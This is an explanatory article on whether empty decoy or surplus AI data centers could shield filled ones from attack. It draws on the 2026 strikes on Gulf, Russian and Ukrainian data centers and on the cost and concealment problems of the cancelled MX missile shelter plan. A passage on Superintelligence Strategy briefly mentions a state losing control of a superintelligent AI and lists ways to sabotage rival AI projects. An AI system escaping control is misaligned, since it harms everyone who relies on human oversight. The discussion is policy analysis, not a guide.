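# Decoy and surplus data centers as protection against attack, and the precedent of the MX missile shelters

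## Why a state might build data centers it does not fill

AI data centers are large buildings full of the specialized chips that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence. A surplus or decoy data center would be a building that looks the same but that a state deliberately leaves without working chips, to help protect the filled ones from attack. A rival that wants to destroy a state's AI chips, and sees thirty similar buildings of which only ten hold any, must either strike all thirty or accept that some of its weapons will hit empty buildings. Whether unfilled buildings would really protect filled ones this way mattered little in practice until March 2026, when a state deliberately bombed commercial data centers for the first time.

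### The parts of an AI data center

From the outside, a data center looks like a nondescript warehouse, according to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute. Inside are rows of racks, the steel cabinets that hold the servers. A rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. Electricity comes from generators on the site or through a substation, a fenced yard where transformers lower the grid's high voltage to one the building can use. Most data centers also keep industrial backup generators for blackouts, and one campus proposed for rural Utah would have its own gas pipeline feeding a nine-gigawatt power station. A cooling plant moves heat from the racks to the outside air, usually by pumping water or another coolant past the equipment and then through chillers, fans or evaporative towers on the roof or in the yard. Fibre-optic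 cables connect the chips to one another and the site to the rest of the world.

Most of a data center can be built without installing any chips. A building with no computing equipment is called a shell, and a shell with electricity and cooling already installed is called a powered shell.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a working data center leaves it as heat. Chips compute by moving small electric charges billions of times a second, and the resistance of wires and transistors turns the energy of each movement into heat. Fans and pumps also produce heat through friction. An aluminum smelter stores a good part of its electricity in the metal it ships, but a data center sends out only pulses of light through fibre, which carry negligible energy. So a site whose computing equipment draws 100 megawatts (its IT load) has to shed 100 megawatts of heat from that equipment for as long as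 it runs, plus the heat from cooling machinery and electrical losses. Some larger data centers consume up to 5 million gallons of water a day, according to the Modern War Institute article, and evaporating that much water carries off roughly 500 megawatts of heat. Systems that bring liquid directly to the chip need less water but produce the same amount of heat.

### From an argument about sabotage to drone strikes

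Before any AI data centers were attacked, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, gave reasons to expect such attacks. The paper concerns superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state racing to build it could lose control of the system, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and perhaps gain weapons and an economy that leave its rivals at its mercy. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it finishes, and because every state can foresee this, every state has reason not to start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

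"Superintelligence Strategy" lists the ways a state could stop a rival's AI project, in order of escalation. They begin with espionage, followed by covert sabotage such as corrupting a training run, open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or on nearby power plants, physical strikes on data centers or power plants, and finally a wider war. The paper expects that some leaders may contemplate physical strikes but calls them "likely unnecessary", since quieter methods should be enough. Unfilled buildings are worth less as more of the threat becomes digital. They could confuse someone choosing targets for missiles, but they would not stop a bribed engineer or a hacker who reaches the chips through a network and doesn't need to know which building they are in.

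Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that a state could not shield such a project. They write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and that burying one would take three to five times as long as a standard build and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. They add that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, expanding it later would be even harder, and a rival could sabotage the site during the long construction. Burial is the only physical protection they consider in that passage, and they do not discuss multiplying the number of targets.

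A year later, physical strikes on data centers began, in a war that had little to do with superintelligence. Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone or its debris came down nearby. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in places, water damage from fire suppression.

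Banks, payment platforms and consumer services across the region lost service. Chan compared the outage with earlier AWS software failures, which had spread around the world, and judged it localized and limited. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the disruption as extensive. Both can be right, since Chan compares it with global outages and CSIS looks at the Gulf. Customers who had kept their data in one place suffered the lasting losses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that AWS concluded in September that it could not restore access to data stored only in two of the facilities, although most customers had by then rebuilt from backups or from copies in other regions.

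On 11 March an outlet tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. CSIS counted six IBM facilities among them, and five each belonging to AWS and Microsoft. The Modern War Institute article reports that about a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai and Iran declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate military targets. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables serving them would be targets again if fighting resumed.

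That same month the practice spread to the war between Russia and Ukraine. After Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, Ukrainian drones hit three sites of Yandex, the Russian search and cloud company, in Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on the 9th and Vladimir on the 11th. The Kaluga site covers 1.4 million square feet and has a capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. On 14 October drones reached a data center in Balakovo owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and on the 18th one in St. Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives these dates and adds that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to such a building. On 19 October a Russian ballistic missile destroyed the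 equipment at a data center of the Ukrainian telecom company Datagroup beyond recovery, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). By 26 October Ukraine had also attacked facilities of Russia's Federal Tax Service.

The Iranian strikes on data centers are mostly a warning about the idea of hiding chips among empty buildings. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense institute RUSI, offers three plausible motives for them, which are to impose costs on the Gulf states and American companies, to hurt military users of the cloud and learn something about them, and to disrupt daily life. The paper considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites held any military work. An expensive building with a famous owner is a target for an attacker that mainly wants to impose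 costs and send a message, whether or not the building has chips in it.

The Ukrainian strikes are closer to the case Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind. They appeared to be aimed at Moscow's AI ambitions, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The three Yandex sites housed all of the company's working supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 chips that Western sanctions make hard to replace. Russia is not a contender for superintelligence, though. Sberbank estimates that it is up to nine months behind the leaders, and a Kremlin-aligned university cited in the Council on Foreign Relations article estimates that Russia is three to five years behind.

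The Balakovo strike is the nearest thing on record to an attack on an unfilled data center, although nobody has said publicly how much equipment was in the building. Russian state media had said in 2024 that the site would host the country's biggest supercomputer, but that machine was not due to start work until 2027, and Sberbank reported no interruption to its services after the attack. The strike gives some support to the case for surplus sites, since the drones that flew to Balakovo did not hit a running supercomputer somewhere else. But Ukraine evidently thought the site worth hitting before its main machine was running, which suggests that an attacker may value the building and its power supply for their own sake.

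### Hardening, dispersal, concealment and location uncertainty

Governments have begun to react, and public discussion tends to run several different kinds of protection together.

Hardening makes a site more difficult to destroy once an enemy has found it. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a task force under Russia's Ministry of Digital Development recommended putting new data centers of strategic importance underground or in bunkers and giving existing ones layered defenses. The state-controlled telecom company Rostelecom is considering underground data centers of its own, according to ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026). One Russian investor, quoted in Николаев's *Дата-центры в России разделят на три категории по уровню угроз* (2026), expects protective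 measures to add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of a facility. That is plausible for nets and jammers but hard to reconcile with what Hendrycks and colleagues expect burial to cost, although they were writing about the largest machines in the world. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that reinforced or buried halls may still fail against sustained swarms of cheap drones, or when the attacker targets the power supply outside. Disabling transformers, generators or cooling can take a large cluster offline without damaging its chips.

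Dispersal spreads the chips over more sites so that no single strike destroys much. The UAE had planned a single campus of ten square miles with a capacity of five gigawatts, but six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it is now revising that plan because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the replacement as a network of smaller sites. The revised plan also involves hardening. A Chinese-language account of the Reuters report, *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (凤凰网, 2026), mentions air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, some underground halls and perhaps military data centers inside mountains. It adds that the first phase of the original campus is going ahead much as planned.

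Cloud companies have long spread out their data centers so that others can take over when one fails. AWS, for example, divides each of its regions into at least three physically separate zones within 60 miles of one another. But every site is still worth attacking, and an attacker with enough weapons can hit them one after another. Fortune reports that Yandex had rehearsed for the loss of one of its data centers and then lost three in four days.

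Concealment means that the rival does not know a site exists. This is difficult for AI data centers, which are very large, mostly stand above ground and cannot move. The Brookings paper calls them "costly to conceal", and an IT professor whom Chan interviewed also thought they were hard to hide. Still, Amazon typically does not disclose how many data centers it operates, and it keeps the locations of its Pentagon-only facilities from the public, according to The Intercept. The Russian recommendation to make buildings less visible from the air is a weaker measure. It might disrupt a drone's final approach, but it will not prevent a rival from locating a warehouse with a substation. Once the rival finds a site, concealment no longer protects it.

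Under location uncertainty, a rival may know the coordinates of every building and still be unable to tell which ones hold chips. Buildings this large are nearly impossible to hide, but with this approach the owner has to hide only their contents. Whether that is easier depends on the sites' signatures, the observable traces, such as heat or power draw, that differ between a filled site and an unfilled one.

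Outsiders can rarely tell what work the chips in a given data center are doing, which is a different uncertainty from whether the building holds chips at all. RUSI points out that cloud customers' workloads move between sites and that providers do not publish where they run them. A lawyer interviewed by The Intercept said that cloud infrastructure is often opaque even to the companies that run it. This uncertainty may complicate the legal case for a strike, but it does not protect the chips, because they are in the building whatever they are computing.

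### Surplus sites and decoy sites

A state that wants attackers to be unsure where its AI chips are needs some buildings without chips. It could build surplus sites, which are powered shells that could take chips later, or decoy sites, which are built only to look filled and could not run AI chips without major further work.

A surplus site, unlike a decoy, has uses apart from deception: its owner can fill it when more chips arrive, or perhaps move equipment there from a damaged site, and might have wanted the spare capacity anyway. The owner also does not have to lie about what the site is, only keep secret whether anything is inside. A decoy can leave out expensive equipment that is not visible from outside, but it has to look convincingly like a working site, and it loses nearly all its value once the rival identifies it. Because the owner can use a surplus site's capacity, the rival also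 has a reason to fear it that does not apply to a decoy.

No public proposal to protect data centers with decoys or surplus sites has turned up in English- or Russian-language news coverage of the strikes, though an older or more obscure one may exist. The Russian measures Николаев lists include nets, jamming, lower visibility and backups of critical services, but not decoys. The reported changes to the UAE's plan do not include decoys either. The Intercept compared data centers to the missile silos of the American Upper Midwest, the so-called nuclear sponge meant to draw Soviet warheads away from cities, but those silos held missiles and their locations were not secret.

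The most fully worked-out precedent for unfilled data centers is a plan for missile shelters. Between 1979 and 1981, the United States planned to secretly move about 200 MX missiles, a new intercontinental weapon, among about 4,600 hardened shelters. The government cancelled the scheme, known as multiple protective shelters (MPS), before building any of the shelters.

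## How the MX shelter plan was meant to work

In 1979 the United States kept 1,054 intercontinental missiles in underground silos, and the Soviet Union knew where all of them were. A silo can protect a missile from a distant nuclear explosion, but not from a close one. The newest Soviet missiles each carried several warheads and were becoming accurate enough to land them close to the silos. Soule and Davison (1979), in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), expected that by the early to middle 1980s the Soviet Union could destroy more than 90 percent of the silo force with about 2,000 warheads, roughly a third of those on its land-based missiles. It could use the other 4,000 against other targets, such as American bomber bases.

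Some critics thought this danger was only theoretical. Medalia (1981) summarized their case in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, a report from Congress's research service. Neither side had ever flown a missile over the North Pole, so irregularities in the earth's gravity might push warheads off course by an unknown amount. Early explosions would disable warheads arriving soon after. Thousands of weapons would have to work almost perfectly in an attack that nobody could rehearse. Defenders of the estimate answered that two decades of satellite surveys and test flights had measured the gravitational errors well. Few people in Washington wanted to rely on the critics' doubts, because deterrence depended on whether Soviet leaders believed an attack would succeed.

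According to Soule and Davison, stronger silos would no longer protect the missiles, because accurate warheads would soon threaten any fixed target whose location the Soviet Union knew. Missiles on ordinary trucks or trains would be hard to find, but the public was unlikely to accept nuclear weapons on its roads and railways. If the Air Force kept the trucks inside a military base, the Soviet Union could bombard the whole base.

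Under the multiple protective shelters plan, missiles would move among concrete shelters in what Medalia called a "giant shell game". The shelters would be far enough apart that one warhead could destroy only one, so the Soviet Union would have to use at least one warhead on every shelter, empty or not. Missiles would survive only if the Soviet Union could not tell which shelters held them and the shelters outnumbered the warheads it could deliver. CBO assumed that the hiding would work and calculated how many shelters would be enough.

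### From vertical shelters to the final layout

By 1978 several study groups preferred vertical shelters, which resembled silos but gave less protection against blast. Large trucks would carry the missiles between shelters on special roads. The Air Force estimated that 200 MX missiles in 4,500 vertical shelters would cost about $30 billion, compared with $32 billion for horizontal shelters. A third design, in which trains carried the missiles along trenches with removable roofs, would cost about $36 billion, although that figure came from a two-week study.

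Vertical shelters would have made it difficult for the Soviet Union to count American missiles, as arms control required. On 8 June 1979 the White House announced that President Carter had decided to build the MX, but it left the basing design open. Granum (1979), in *Remarks by the Deputy Press Secretary on the President's Decision*, promised only a mobile system that would be "both survivable and verifiable". In September Carter chose horizontal shelters in 200 clusters of 23, each with one missile. A closed loop of road would connect the shelters in each cluster, and the plan became known as the "racetrack". The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) acknowledges that vertical shelters were harder and slightly cheaper. It says the horizontal design was chosen because crews could move the missiles much faster if the Soviet Union discovered where they were, and because it suited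 the treaty's counting procedures.

The department revised the design again in April and May 1980. The General Accounting Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress, and GAO's *The MX Weapon System* (1981) lists the changes:

- Straight roads replaced the loops, and missiles would travel from the assembly area to the clusters by road instead of by rail.
- A single vehicle that carried, raised and fired the missile gave way to a transporter and a separate launcher. The launcher would stay in the shelter with the missile and move partly outside to fire.
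- The new transporter concealed its own cargo, so the department dropped a separate shield vehicle.
- Missiles could no longer dash from one shelter to another during an attack, but a transporter already on the road could still reach a shelter before the warheads landed.
- The shelters became smaller, and the planned purchase now included simulators, dummy loads that reproduce a missile's weight and other signatures.
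- The minimum distance between shelters fell from 7,000 to 5,000 feet, and each cluster gained room for 34 or 35 shelters in case the Soviet threat grew.

In the final layout, each shelter was a concrete tube 171 feet long under five feet of earth, on average 6,000 feet from the next. The transporter was 201 feet long and weighed 1.6 million pounds loaded. On each trip it would stop at all 23 shelters in a cluster, so that nobody watching could tell where it had left the missile. In normal times a missile might change shelters every six months, but in a crisis the Air Force could move all 200 in about nine hours. The system needed about 9,000 miles of road. At the preferred site, in Nevada and Utah, it would spread over an area about the size of Pennsylvania, although fences would close off only 33 square miles.

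### A Soviet attack, step by step

Soule and Davison analyzed a somewhat larger system than the one the government chose. They assumed the United States wanted 1,000 warheads to survive a Soviet first strike, enough to destroy most industrial targets in the Soviet Union. Using an Air Force cost model, they found that the cheapest system that met this goal was 310 MX missiles, each with ten warheads, in 5,500 vertical shelters.

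| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet warheads on 820 multiple-warhead missiles | 3,080 + 2,400 + 448 | 5,928 |
| Warheads aimed at older American silos | 744 silos × 2 | 1,488 |
| Warheads left for the shelters | 5,928 − 1,488 | 4,440 |
| Warheads that work and arrive | 4,440 × 0.85 | 3,774 |
| Shelters destroyed | 3,774 × 0.98 | about 3,700 |
| Shelters that survive | 5,500 − 3,700 | about 1,800, or 33 percent |
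| MX missiles that survive | 310 × 0.33 | about 100, with 1,000 warheads |

The limit of 820 missiles comes from SALT II, an arms treaty that the two governments concluded in June 1979 and the Senate never ratified. The calculation also assumes that the Soviet Union would not put more warheads on each missile than it had already tested. It assigns two warheads to each old silo in case the first fails, but at most one to each shelter, because the Soviet Union does not have enough for two. Soule and Davison left out Soviet submarine missiles, which were too inaccurate for this attack, and single-warhead missiles, which they expected the Soviet Union to hold back or use elsewhere. They also assumed that exploding warheads would not disable others nearby, which makes the attack look somewhat more effective than it might have been.

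Of the 1,800 surviving shelters, about 1,060 survive because the Soviet Union has no warhead to aim at them, and about 740 because the warhead aimed at them fails. Warhead failures therefore account for about two-fifths of the protection.

If the United States has placed the missiles at random, about a third of them survive, because about a third of the shelters do. The number that survive varies little by chance, with a standard deviation of only about eight for 310 missiles. Soule and Davison put the chance that fewer than 80 would survive at 10 percent, but under random placement it is less than 1 percent. Chance would matter far more to a state hiding five or ten data centers.

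The whole system would have cost $34.7 billion in 1980 dollars: $9.9 billion to develop and buy the missiles, $19.4 billion for the shelters and the rest of the basing system, and $5.4 billion for twelve and a half years of operation. The total excludes the nuclear warheads, whose price was secret.

The same calculation gives a worse result for the system the government chose, with 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters. About 1,085 shelters would survive, along with 47 missiles carrying 470 warheads.

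### Why half a system protects almost nothing

The number of missiles saved is not proportional to the number of shelters. Soule and Davison calculated that the first 2,500 shelters, nearly half of the system they analyzed, would save only about 150 warheads. With so few shelters, the Soviet Union could aim two warheads at most of them. Under CBO's assumptions, a shelter has about a 17 percent chance of surviving one warhead and about a 4 percent chance of surviving two.

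At that stage, an extra shelter helps only by drawing a second warhead away from another shelter, which raises the expected number of surviving shelters by about 0.3. Once there are as many shelters as attacking warheads, the Soviet Union has no warhead left to aim at the next shelter, so each extra shelter adds one surviving shelter. Medalia drew a similar curve for an attack with 2,700 warheads, with survival rising slowly up to 2,700 shelters and quickly after that.

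This is why a cheaper version of the plan, which the Reagan administration considered in 1981, made little sense. It would have put 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters. Medalia judged that it would have very poor prospects in a determined attack unless antimissile weapons defended it. Under CBO's assumptions, about four of the 100 missiles would survive if the Soviets aimed two warheads at each shelter.

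The threshold also affected what Congress could buy. A system that saved 500 warheads would cost $30.9 billion, and one that saved 2,000 would cost $40.7 billion, so the first 500 would cost about three times as much as the next 1,500 together. Soule and Davison called the system "indivisible", because Congress could not cut the number of shelters without defeating the purpose. They also pointed out that the date the last shelters were ready mattered much more than the date the first missile was. On the schedule they used, construction would begin in 1984 and finish in 1990 or 1991, and the system would save very few warheads until the late 1980s.

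Even below the threshold, shelters would use up Soviet warheads. Medalia calculated that the Soviet Union could destroy most of the 2,152 warheads on existing American land-based missiles with 1,052 of its own, but would need at least 23 to destroy one MX with its ten warheads. If the Soviet Union used most of its arsenal this way, it would be weaker than the United States afterward, because the Americans had more weapons on bombers and submarines. Soule and Davison thought the shelters might be useful for this reason even if no MX survived.

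Surplus data centers would have the same threshold at much smaller numbers. If a state has ten filled sites and twenty empty ones, and its rival can deliver a reliable weapon to all thirty, the empty sites save no chips and only make the attack more expensive. The added expense was a serious obstacle when each weapon was a nuclear warhead on an intercontinental missile, but it is a smaller one when a drone carrying a small explosive charge can do lasting damage.

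### Why an extra shelter was cheap

The plan could work only if a shelter cost much less than a missile. Soule and Davison estimated that another 5,500 shelters would add as much as $14 billion to the price, at about $2.6 million each. Part of that cost came from the distance between shelters, and spacing them 4,000 feet apart instead of 7,000 would lower it to $1.8 million each.

A shelter was cheap mainly because it was almost empty. Each missile traveled in a steel canister with the equipment that kept it ready and launched it, including temperature and humidity controls, shock absorbers, emergency batteries, communications, electronics for programming the guidance system and a launch mechanism. One set of this equipment cost about $4.6 million, considerably more than the shelter around it. If the sets moved with the missiles, the United States would need 310 of them, for about $1.4 billion.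 Putting one in each of the 5,500 shelters would have cost more than $20 billion.

The Department of Defense also considered putting a rocket booster in every silo and moving only the "front end", the guidance system and warheads, between silos. The front end made up about half the cost of a missile and was much easier to transport, so the department expected substantial savings. But it found that the extra boosters would cost more than it could save with smaller transporters, lighter decoys and simpler roads.

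A surplus data center is closer to this rejected design than to an MX shelter. Its owner might be able to move the chips, but has to buy a substation, backup generators and a cooling plant for every site.

### Soviet growth and the SALT II limits

If the Soviet Union responded by building more warheads, the United States would need more shelters to save the same 1,000 warheads. Soule and Davison priced several possibilities for the 1990s in 1980 dollars.

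| Soviet land-based force | Soviet warheads | Shelters needed | MX missiles needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 multiple-warhead missiles, under a stricter treaty | 3,900 | 3,200 | 250 | $27 billion |
| 820 missiles, no response to the MX | 5,928 | 5,500 | 310 | $35 billion |
| 820 missiles, with the most warheads SALT II allows | 8,200 | 7,700 | 360 | $41 billion |
| 1,400 missiles, with existing warheads | 9,100 | 8,900 | 380 | $45 billion |
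| 820 missiles, with more but smaller warheads | 15,000 | 13,800 | 420 | $48 billion |
| 1,400 missiles, with more but smaller warheads | 23,000 | 21,000 | 520 | $63 billion |

Going from 9,100 to 15,000 warheads adds only $3 billion because smaller warheads would let the United States place the additional shelters closer together.

The United States had some cost advantage in this race. A large warhead on a new missile would cost the Soviet Union up to $8 million, while the shelters and missiles to offset it would cost about $3 million. Smaller warheads on converted missiles would be cheaper for the Soviet Union, but offsetting them would also cost less, at $1.4 million to $1.8 million each. The Department of Defense was confident that it could add shelters faster and at lower cost than the Soviet Union could add warheads. GAO was not convinced, objecting that the department had not examined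 whether it could obtain land for up to 4,600 more shelters, or build 2,000 shelters a year instead of 1,150. Soule and Davison also doubted that relative cost would decide the outcome, since the Soviet Union had probably spent more on air defense over the years than the United States had spent on getting its bombers through.

Antimissile weapons offered a way to avoid building thousands of extra shelters. The United States would know which shelters held missiles, so it could defend those and ignore warheads falling on the rest. Suppose two missiles are hidden among 40 shelters and the Soviet Union increases its reliable warheads from 20 to 40. The United States could save one missile, on average, either by building 40 more shelters or by using two interceptors that each have an even chance of stopping a warhead. But the Antiballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned mobile defenses of this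 kind, and the United States would have had to renegotiate or abandon it.

Limiting Soviet warheads by treaty was cheaper, and the MX plan depended heavily on SALT II for this. The treaty capped the number of multiple-warhead missiles and restricted how many warheads each side could test on one missile. Without it, the Soviet Union could have had 1,400 such missiles by 1987 if it had kept deploying 125 a year. But the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985, several years before the shelters would be complete.

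SALT II also put no general limit on missiles that the Soviet Union built but did not place in silos. About 1,000 extra Soviet warheads would have cut the number of surviving American warheads in the CBO base case from 1,000 to 500, and another 5,500 would have cut it to fewer than 150. The Soviet Union could have reduced the survivors that far with about 2,000 extra warheads in all if it could detect every missile that failed and launch a replacement in time, which Soule and Davison considered an extreme case. Doubling the system to 11,000 shelters would have preserved 1,000 American warheads against 4,500 extra Soviet ones and cost up to $14 billion.

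By February 1981 the SALT II treaty was still unratified. GAO reported that, according to the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters might be too few even if the Soviet Union kept to the treaty's limits. Without a treaty, the Air Force's options for meeting a moderate increase in the threat would add between $13 billion and $31 billion to the cost. GAO concluded that nobody could yet predict how large the system would become or what it would cost. A state that relied on surplus data centers would find it even harder to predict how many it needed, since no treaty limits how many drones or conventional missiles its rivals can build.

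President Reagan cancelled the shelters on 2 October 1981, arguing that they would be as vulnerable as the existing silos no matter how many the United States built. In *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, Sevin (2019) lists concerns that had led the new administration to reconsider the plan, including the difficulty of "outguessing the Soviet threat", the plan's environmental effects, and doubts about whether the missiles would stay hidden.

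## Why confidence in hiding the MX missiles fell

The case for the shelters assumed that Soviet planners could not tell an occupied shelter from an empty one. The Air Force called this concealment "preservation of location uncertainty". GAO described it as "an absolute requirement" that would affect the missiles' survival more than any other factor. If the Soviet Union learned where all 200 missiles were, it could aim two warheads at each and ignore the other 4,400 shelters. Under CBO's assumptions, about eight missiles would survive those 400 warheads.

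### What a missile would give away

An MX in its canister was large, heavy and slightly warm, and contained steel, rocket fuel, electronics and nuclear warheads. Soule and Davison list its possible signatures as mass, heat, magnetism, and chemical, nuclear and electromagnetic emissions. The guidance system also made noise. A sensor that picked up any of these through the concrete, or from a passing transporter, might show which shelters held missiles.

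Trucks and repair crews could also reveal where a missile was. If a transporter stopped only where it was leaving a missile, or if crews visited only shelters with a missile to repair, the Soviet Union might be able to locate the missiles from satellite photographs alone.

The Air Force could weaken some signatures at the source. Keeping the guidance system dormant would reduce its heat, and degaussing would neutralize the magnetic field of the missile and its canister. The shelter's concrete and the transporter's body would block some other emissions. The Air Force would have to imitate the remaining signatures at every empty shelter. Soule and Davison describe these countermeasures for the vertical shelters that the Air Force favored in early 1979.

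| What might reveal a missile | Planned countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Weight | Metal rods as heavy as a missile in its canister |
| Heat and sound from the guidance system | Heat and noise generators in the simulators |
| Traces of rocket fuel | Chemicals added to the simulators |
| Radiation from the warheads | Nuclear material added to the transporters |
| Electricity use | The same current at every shelter |
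| Messages reporting a malfunction | Messages from empty shelters at random times |
| Visits by repair crews | False repairs at empty shelters |
| Deliveries and removals | Stops at empty shelters as well as occupied ones |

To deliver a missile, the crew would position the transporter over a shelter, remove the door, stand the missile's container upright and lower the canister into the shelter. The crew would then pick up a set of metal rods stored between the shelter's inner wall and the space for the canister. The rods weighed as much as the canister and missile, so the transporter would be as heavy when it left as when it arrived. At several other shelters the crew would lower the rods and pull them out again, which from above would look like a delivery.

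Repairs would require similar acting. Crews would visit shelters that held only rods and behave exactly as they did when something was broken. Each missile would need work at a maintenance building a few times a year. Transporters would also visit empty shelters when they collected the missile and when they returned it. If the imitation was good enough, the Air Force would not need to move missiles at any other time, which would keep operating costs down.

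The trench design, which Soule and Davison also considered, would have required less deception because missiles would travel out of sight under the trench roofs and crews would not have to fake repairs. If trains could move the missiles after a Soviet attack had begun, the missiles' survival would also depend less on having kept their locations secret until then. But sensors near a trench might detect the sound of the trains, so the Air Force might have needed heavy dummy loads that moved along the trenches and made the same sounds.

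The horizontal design that the government eventually chose replaced the rods with much larger simulators. According to Medalia, each was an arch of steel and concrete that weighed 500,000 pounds, about as much as a missile on its launcher. Every shelter and every transporter would contain either a missile or a simulator. At each stop the transporter would exchange its load for the one in the shelter, whether or not either load was the missile. A cluster with 23 shelters, one transporter and one missile would therefore need 23 simulators. The whole system would need 4,600, which together would weigh more than a million tons.

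CBO's base case included more than $900 million for countermeasures, which was less than 3 percent of the total, or about $165,000 for each of the 5,500 shelters. CBO made this estimate before the Air Force adopted the heavier simulators, and it counted the false visits separately in operating costs. Still, a stored missile is fairly easy to imitate because it does very little. An empty shelter had to match only the power used by a canister's electronics and climate controls, while an empty data center would have to match the power used by thousands of working chips.

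### How the secret could get out

The countermeasures all had to work at once, because the Soviets needed only one reliable difference to tell a missile from a decoy. If a simulator matched a missile's weight, heat and magnetism but did not give off the right traces of rocket fuel, a chemical sensor could still tell them apart. Suppose that each of six signatures had a 95 percent chance of staying masked for the life of the system, and that failures were independent. The chance that all six stayed masked would be 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. In addition, the Air Force could mask only the signatures it had thought of.

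Finding a missile would also reveal that the shelters around it were empty. Soule and Davison give the example of 20 shelters that the Soviet Union knows contain one missile. Once it finds the missile, it knows the other 19 are empty. In the final layout, with 23 shelters in each cluster, the Soviet Union could aim two warheads at the occupied shelter instead of one at each of the 23, and use the other 21 elsewhere.

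Under CBO's assumptions, the Soviet Union would have had about 4,220 warheads to use against 4,600 shelters, a shortage of 380. Finding 19 of the 200 missiles would have saved 399 warheads, which would have covered the shortage and let the Soviet Union attack every shelter that might still hold a missile.

The system was fragile in this way because each cluster had exactly one missile, an arrangement that helped the Soviet Union count missiles under an arms treaty. If the Air Force had instead scattered 200 missiles at random among all 4,600 shelters, finding one would have revealed almost nothing about where the others were. Similarly, a rival learns more from each discovery if a state has announced how many buildings on each data center campus are full than if it has announced only a national total, or nothing.

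The Soviet Union would also have time to develop better sensors. The Air Force planned to finish the shelters in 1989 and was estimating costs to the year 2000, so the masks would have to defeat sensors not yet invented. Guy Barasch of Los Alamos National Laboratory, whom Medalia quotes, thought the United States could keep the missiles hidden during the 1980s but had "concerns about 20 or 25 years from now". Soule and Davison expected that each advance in sensors might require a new countermeasure, which the Air Force would have to install at thousands of sites. An improvement costing $200,000 per shelter would total $920 million, roughly what CBO had allowed for all the original countermeasures.

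Soule and Davison caution that the United States might have little or no warning, before a war began, that the Soviet Union could locate its missiles. The Air Force could estimate the number of Soviet missiles by satellite and build more shelters if that number grew, but it had no similar way to measure what Soviet intelligence knew. Soviet leaders would have had good reason to keep quiet about finding the missiles, since the Air Force would respond by changing its simulators or moving the missiles.

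If the Air Force doubted that the missiles' locations were still secret, it could move all 200 missiles to new shelters in about nine hours, which GAO mentions as a possible response. The move would make a stolen list of locations useless, but a sensor that could tell a missile from a simulator would work just as well afterward, and sensors along the roads might detect the missiles more easily while they traveled. Bad weather could also prevent the move. GAO reports that the Air Force had not designed the transporter or the cluster roads to work in all weather, and that adding this ability to the transporter alone would cost about $600 million.

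### Sensors outside the fence

Most of a missile's signatures fade quickly with distance, so a device on the ground near a shelter would have had a better chance of detecting them than a satellite. The Air Force planned to fence only a small plot around each shelter, an approach called point security, rather than keep people out of the whole deployment area. Soule and Davison thought this would make hidden sensors especially worrying.

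Each shelter sat on a small fenced plot. The 33 square miles of fenced land, divided among 4,600 shelters, come to about 4.6 acres each, which is a square less than 450 feet on each side. The shelter itself was 171 feet long. The public could move freely outside the fence, so an agent posing as a hiker could legally have stood within a few hundred feet of a nuclear missile.

According to GAO, the Air Force planned to guard the area with 100 to 300 long-range radar sites, air and ground patrols, equipment to detect people planting or collecting sensors, and helicopters that could reach any threatened place within 30 minutes. But in February 1981 the Air Force was still designing this system, and GAO did not expect a final version for some time.

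Guards who found a suspicious device might also have lacked the authority to do anything about it. GAO warned that existing law might not let them search for sensors, seize them, or control the activities of suspected agents outside the fences. The Air Force was considering three changes:

- A ban on sensing devices, similar to the laws against photographing vital military installations.
- A law making their use a felony, so that federal officers could arrest someone on reasonable grounds without having witnessed the offense.
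- Easements reaching 150 feet out from every shelter and from the middle of every cluster road, which would give the Air Force a clear right to search there.

An official told GAO that these measures would not interfere with legitimate uses of sensing devices, such as mineral exploration. That would have made them hard to enforce in Nevada, which has a large mining industry. Prospectors find ore with magnetometers and gravity meters, the same instruments an agent might use to look for a missile.

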